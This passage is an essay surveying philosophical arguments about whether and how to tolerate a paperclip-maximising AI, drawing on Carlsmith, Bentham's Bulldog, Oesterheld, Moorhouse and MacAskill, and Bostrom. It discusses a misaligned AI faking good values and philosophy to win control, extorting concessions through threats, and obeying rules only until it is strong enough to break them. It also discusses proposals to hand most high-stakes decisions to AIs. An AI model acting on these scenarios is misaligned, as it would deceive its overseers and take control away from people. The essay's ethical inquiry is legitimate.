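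In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that even if he strongly disagreed with an advanced AI's values, he would see value in satisfying its preferences for their own sake. That general principle still covers the maximiser. But he also sees a point in alignment, because he cares about people who are alive now, and they would obviously be better off with AIs that shared their preferences.

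### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

If unaligned AIs might do as well as humans, AIs that are better than us at ethics might do much better. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should eventually let such AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Forethought, a research organisation, published the essay as a guest post.

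The essay describes three kinds of future. In an optimal world, AIs or people use resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a bargain between reasonable moral theories, weighted by how many people would accept each theory after careful reflection. In an unguided world, nobody aims for the right values or for a compromise. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. An unguided world would then have less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

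These differences are so large partly because plausible theories can disagree completely about the best use of a universe. Suppose we can create a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 each or a billion lives with a welfare of 100 each. Someone who adds up welfare prefers the trillion lives, by 1,000 billion to 100 billion. Someone who thinks a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above 2 subtracts 2 from each life's welfare before adding, and so prefers the billion lives, by 98 billion to −1,000 billion.

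Bentham's Bulldog doubts that humans would find the right answer, or act on it if an AI told them, and cites how little attention people pay to the suffering of wild animals. Some worry that AIs might arrive at values we find alien, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values will drift too unless somebody locks them in. Still, we might reasonably prefer some kinds of drift to others, and we would need good evidence that an AI's reflection was leading to better values.

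The essay therefore sets conditions for handing over control to AIs. They should be aligned, good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, consistent and highly intelligent, and they should first have succeeded at less important decisions. A paperclip maximiser would easily be consistent and intelligent enough. It could also run a company very well if that helped it gain power, and write philosophy that impressed the philosophers assessing it. But it would never willingly give up its goal, and Bentham's Bulldog says explicitly that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be extremely bad. Since a maximiser could fake most of the other qualities, much depends on whether we can check what an AI really wants.

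Bentham's Bulldog also suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while reflective AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. A maximiser would accept the rest of the universe but still want the solar system.

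## Tolerating the maximiser without maximising its preferences

We can let a maximiser have a share of the universe without thinking that paperclips are worth anything, and without adding its satisfaction to everyone else's in a single total. We often treat our neighbours this way. We may think a man's stamp collection is a waste of time, but we leave it alone because it belongs to him.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith calls a broader version of this attitude niceness. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. Carlsmith would also help agents with different values on their own terms when this requires little sacrifice, and he would not enslave or oppress them. He rejected pure preference utilitarianism in his earlier dilemma, and he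 wants a position between serving everybody's preferences and ignoring them.

A budget can keep such help within limits. If Ada sets aside 1% of her income for other people's odd projects, a thousand maximisers have to share that 1%. If she were trying to maximise total satisfaction instead, enough of them could take over her life.

### Humans who like paperclips

Carlsmith separates two worries about powerful maximisers. One is that they will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. The other is that they will gain control of most of the universe's resources and use them for paperclips, leaving almost nothing we value in the future. People often combine these into one complaint, that the machines have the wrong values.

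He examines the worry about resources on its own by imagining a society much like ours, except that it includes a sect of humans who like paperclips. The sect appeared in the 1960s and has grown ever since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They stack boxes of them in their gardens, and the richest members own whole warehouses.

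As long as the sect is a minority, Carlsmith doesn't think liberals should see its values as a problem. Other people spend their free time listening to noise music or watching bad television while drunk. He calls wanting to stop them a meddling preference, a preference about what somebody else does within a sphere that is properly theirs, such as their home or body. Liberals don't tolerate everything that happens in private. Parents may not torture their children at home, and Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't be allowed to torture digital minds on a home computer either. But in these cases outsiders usually cross one boundary to stop somebody violating another, whereas filling a garden with paperclips doesn't violate anyone's boundaries.

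Carlsmith then imagines the sect becoming dominant. Its members are cleverer, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. They make other people richer and healthier, and gain power only through fair and voluntary dealings. Soon they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else will keep secure estates that are huge by today's standards, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

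Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, even with everyone's basic rights secure, but a very different kind of problem from mass murder. He compares it to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory. Each may try to get there first, but neither is invading the other, and a country that attacked its rival for trying to win would be the aggressor.

The difference affects how much force we may use. In Carlsmith's example, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you if you have no other way to survive. But you may not run over five people on the road, even if that is the only way to reach hospital in time to survive. The sect is more like the people on the road, because its members are in the way of a future we would prefer but aren't attacking anyone.

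### Wanting paperclips and taking steel

If Carlsmith is right about the sect, we can condemn the maximiser in Bostrom's warning without showing that a desire for paperclips is illegitimate. That machine does wrong by taking what belongs to other people, including their lives. If it had the same desire but used only its own steel, we could tolerate it as we would an eccentric neighbour.

Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian who wants to maximise pleasure faces the same charge as the paperclip maximiser. Human bodies are an inefficient way to turn atoms into pleasure, since the same matter could run artificial minds designed for bliss. So a utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, take us apart too. Killing us for materials would still be unacceptable, even though most of us think pleasure is a much better goal than paperclips. Utilitarians often reply that respecting rights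 has better results in practice. A weak maximiser could likewise say that respecting rights leads to more paperclips, but neither could use this defence once they were powerful enough to ignore rights safely.

Boundaries also help with cases that are difficult for anyone who adds up preferences. Sadists who want somebody to suffer in a distant desert have no claim, however many of them there are, because the victim's body is not theirs. When a crowd of maximisers and one conservationist disagree about a different patch of desert, the answer depends on who owns it. But if an environmentalist wants a wild valley left alone and a mining company owns it, her wish starts to look like meddling. Many people would answer that ownership shouldn't settle what happens to a valley, and then they need some other reason to side with her.

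### Who owns an empty galaxy?

Respect for property gives little guidance where nobody owns anything yet. Carlsmith cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that about 20 billion galaxies are reachable, and says the distant ones are not ours in any meaningful sense. He admits that talk of racing to settle them sounds colonialist, and stresses that it matters a great deal whether they are really uninhabited.

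Each obvious rule for dividing the galaxies has a drawback. If galaxies go to whoever arrives first, a maximiser has an advantage, because it has no other interests to delay it. If every agent gets an equal share, agents can get more by copying themselves. If every *goal* gets an equal share, people have a reason to split into sects. An auction would favour whoever was already rich, and in Carlsmith's story that is the paperclip sect.

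A liberal could therefore object to the sect's final share even though nobody stole anything. Many liberals think the state may tax the rich to help the poor, and Carlsmith asks whether it could tax rich paperclip makers to help many poor agents who want staples. But this objection is about how much the sect owns, so it would apply equally to a sect that wanted to fill the same galaxies with string quartets.

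### An agent that would not return the favour

The members of Carlsmith's sect aren't strictly paperclip maximisers. They also care about being good neighbours, and he asks us to suppose we know that they will follow the rules even when they are strong enough to break them. An agent whose *only* final goal is paperclips would follow the rules only while that led to more paperclips. It might do so for a century and then break them once that would produce more. The example is therefore good evidence that we should tolerate a desire for paperclips, but weaker evidence that we should tolerate a maximiser.

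We owe something even to those who give us nothing back. We protect babies, for example, though they don't respect anyone's property. A maximiser is more like a burglar who intends to steal again, because it would kill us if it had the chance. We may lock our doors against the burglar, and restrain him if necessary, but we may not torture him or empty his bank account for fun. Similarly, we could keep a maximiser away from weapons and power but let it make paperclips, under supervision, from steel it had earned.

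Carlsmith agrees that liberal societies need hard power to defend themselves against agents that won't cooperate. But he adds that we are the ones creating the AIs, without enough care and for motives that are not always admirable, so we would be partly to blame for any harm they did.

Carlsmith is unusually open to tolerating agents that feel nothing, which would include an unconscious maximiser. He doubts that our present concept of consciousness is clear enough for so much to depend on it morally. Aliens with a slightly different concept might examine our brains and conclude that *we* lacked what they considered essential. He also notes that norms of tolerance developed partly to help agents cooperate, and cooperation works the same way whether or not the other party is conscious. He still doesn't think thermostats should have the vote, and accepts that he needs a better account of where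 to draw the line.

He can hold this view and still be unenthusiastic about serving an unconscious factory. We can leave the factory's steel alone without believing that more steel would be good for the factory.

### Whether liberal limits are neutral

A maximiser could object that property is just our own preference about how matter is arranged. It wants matter made into paperclips, and we want matter divided among owners who each decide what to do with their share. We are prepared to use force to get our arrangement, so it isn't obvious why imposing it should count as tolerance if imposing the maximiser's would be conquest.

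Carlsmith accepts that liberalism is not neutral and that we have to rely on particular, partly human values to decide where the boundaries are. For example, liberals treat torture in a private house as everyone's business but leave the choice of ugly curtains to the owner. Still, liberal rules make room for many more goals than a plan to fill the universe with one thing. They allow the maximiser some paperclips, while its plan would leave us with nothing.

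No Set Gauge, a blog that builds on Carlsmith's essays, describes problems that remain even for people who like liberalism. New technology can make an old freedom dangerous. Unlimited access to computing power may be harmless today, but not once people can use it to torture simulated minds. Yet making today's rights permanent would lock in our current views. Protecting everybody's boundaries requires some central authority, and people who want power will try to capture it. Free competition also favours whatever behaviour is best at gaining power, which may not be the most valuable.

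A paperclip maximiser could therefore prevail even under fair rules. Carlsmith recognises that a world could follow minimal liberal rules and still end up without love, joy or even consciousness. He thinks agents who care about love and joy need enough power to preserve them, as well as good rules.

### Whose wishes to extrapolate

Tolerance could also mean giving the maximiser a say in what happens to everyone. Yudkowsky once proposed that a very advanced AI, if we could align it reliably, should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". As Carlsmith explains it, the AI would work out what people alive today would want if their wishes were idealised, and act on those wishes to the extent that they agreed. In 2004 Yudkowsky imagined programmers who could instead use their own idealised values to determine the future. He argued that they should include the rest of humanity, partly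 out of fairness and partly because they should act as they would want others to act in their place.

Carlsmith asks why the programmers should stop at humans. Suppose that by the time they decide, there are already AIs that are moral patients and at least as intelligent as humans. Excluding them for not being human would be speciesism. If the programmers instead excluded AIs whose different values would make the future worse by human standards, the same reasoning would exclude many humans, and perhaps eventually everyone except the programmers. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that they should include the AIs.

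One could reply, as Christiano does about unaligned AIs, that it is safer to keep control at first and share it later. But the programmers could use the same argument to leave out the rest of humanity. If they really value fairness, their own idealised wishes will include sharing.

Carlsmith answers that you can learn the right choice too late to make it. If your mother is drowning and you stop to ask a genie what to do, the genie may tell you that you should have saved her. Likewise, programmers who take over the world to find out whether they should have done so may already have done something wrong.

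Including a strict maximiser would be awkward in practice, because the AI is supposed to act where idealised wishes agree and a maximiser shares no final goal with anyone else. If the maximiser's disagreement can block decisions, the AI may be unable to do much, but if everyone else can outvote the maximiser, it gains little from taking part. We might do better to give it a fixed amount of steel and no say in other decisions.

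Some humans are a worse problem than the maximiser. Yudkowsky worried that so many people might want conscious, suffering slaves that humanity's extrapolated volition would approve of having them. Carlsmith notes that liberal boundaries rule out keeping slaves but not making paperclips in one's own garden.

His argument for including AIs applies only to those that already exist, so it gives nobody a reason to build a maximiser. Yudkowsky's main advice in 2008 was apparently to avoid creating AIs that are moral patients with values different from ours until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that we will need another plan.

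### Moral weight and bargaining weight

An agent's moral weight is how much its interests matter. Its bargaining weight is how much influence it has over what others will agree to. A newborn baby has full moral weight but almost no bargaining weight, while an unconscious factory with an army might have a great deal of bargaining weight and no moral weight.

Suppose people and a maximiser both want the same 100 asteroids, and a war over them would destroy 20. If people are stronger, they would end the war with 70 and the maximiser with 10. Neither side will accept less than it could get by fighting, but peace would save 20 asteroids, which they could split equally, giving people 80 and the maximiser 20. If the maximiser is stronger, the numbers are reversed.

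| | People | Maximiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War, if people are stronger | 70 | 10 |
| Agreement, if people are stronger | 80 | 20 |
| War, if the maximiser is stronger | 10 | 70 |
| Agreement, if the maximiser is stronger | 20 | 80 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |

The maximiser gets four times as much in one agreement as in the other, although its preferences matter equally in both. People can offer it 20 asteroids to avoid a war without thinking that it matters at all. But if they offer it 50 when they could have kept 80 for themselves, they are probably giving its preferences some moral weight.

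### Trading with a maximiser

Both sides can do better than an even split if they want different things. Suppose 50 of the asteroids are ice and 50 are metal. People value each ice asteroid at 3 and each metal one at 1. The maximiser values each metal asteroid at 1 and has no use for ice. If each side takes half of each kind, people get 100 units on their scale and the maximiser gets 25 on its own. If people take all the ice and the maximiser takes all the metal, they get 150 and 50.

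Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, argue that deals between groups with different moral views could produce enormous gains. In one example, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, and a small minority of utilitarians want as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a minority to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns only a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because their owners would usually rather have his money.

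A maximiser could take the utilitarians' place in this deal, which works because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy within one galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect much smaller gains between two parties that always want more resources and each have only one specific good use for them. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would have little to offer each other unless someone invented an object that counted as both a paperclip and a staple. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that very rich people might turn to whichever of their desires are hardest to satisfy, and then they would compete with the maximiser for every galaxy.

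The maximiser could also use threats. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. A maximiser could extort steel in the same way from anyone who cared about suffering, and people too decent to make threats of their own could lose most of what they had. Tolerating a maximiser therefore can't include letting it make such threats. But Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last.

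### Cooperation between distant agents

Some philosophers think we may have reason to cooperate even with agents we will never meet. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, who can't communicate, each choose between adding $5 to their own winnings and $2 to each other player's. Whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by being selfish. But if all are selfish they get $5 each, and if all are generous they get 19 × $2 = $38 each. Hofstadter argued that players who know they think alike should be generous, because each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose.

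Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who reason as we do but have different goals. Suppose a distant maximiser lives in a region with little metal, where it could look after happy creatures while giving up hardly any paperclips. If we turn some spare asteroids into paperclips for its sake, that may be evidence that agents like it are looking after creatures for our sake.

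The strength of this argument depends on how closely the agents' decisions are correlated. For two agents in a simple version of the game, generosity is worthwhile if

benefit to the other > cost to oneself / (*p* − *q*),

where *p* is the probability that the other agent is generous if you are, and *q* is the probability that it is generous if you aren't. If the two agents make the same choice 80% of the time, *p* − *q* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the benefit has to be at least about 1.7 times the cost. If they make the same choice only 51% of the time, it has to be 50 times the cost. Humans and maximisers may think so differently that the correlation is very weak. People who think that only the effects of a choice matter will reject the argument altogether, since nothing we do can affect the distant maximiser's choice.

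This kind of cooperation gives preferences a different role than preference utilitarianism does. Oesterheld thinks we can leave out any agent that doesn't cooperate on the same basis, whereas a preference utilitarian would count it. He also wants everyone to gain equally from the compromise, which usually means giving more weight to agents with more resources. If a millionaire and a beggar gave each other's wishes equal weight, the millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's and get little in return, so she would have no reason to take part. Oesterheld acknowledges that most people would think it unethical to give a billionaire's interests far more weight than a beggar's.

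He also imagines twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game, with payoffs in hours of torturing a slave instead of dollars. If they think alike, each does best by being generous, which increases the total amount of torture. An agent can therefore be an excellent partner for similar agents and still have a goal that nobody else should help it achieve.

### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that how to share the universe may not be entirely up to us. The "cosmic host" is his term for whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists and may have norms, which we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect. Similarly, if you share a sleeping compartment on a train with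 several people who all want the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it against their wishes.

These norms could determine how much say a maximiser gets. Bostrom's possible systems include one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per joule of available energy, and more votes for more powerful civilisations. He warns us not to pick the system we find fairest and insist on it whatever the host thinks. The norms might also let each civilisation use part of its resources for its own idiosyncratic purposes, and a maximiser would presumably use its part for paperclips.

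Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily it is satisfied. Human values seem fairly easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. A maximiser has no such preference for certainty. So the host might prefer us to build an AI that shares human values.

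However, Bostrom considers the possibility that the host consists mostly of AIs that their makers failed to align, and that such failures generally produce the same goal. The host might then prefer us to fail too. If the shared goal were making paperclips, being a good cosmic citizen could mean building another maximiser.

We don't know what the host's norms are, or whether it has any, so this is not much of a reason to start making paperclips. Even if we did know, we would have to ask why the norms deserved respect. The passengers on the train have a claim on us because they have to breathe the same air, and they would have that claim even if they were too weak to open the window. If the only reason to follow the host's norms were that it could punish us for breaking them, we would have a prudential reason to make paperclips, but not yet a moral one.
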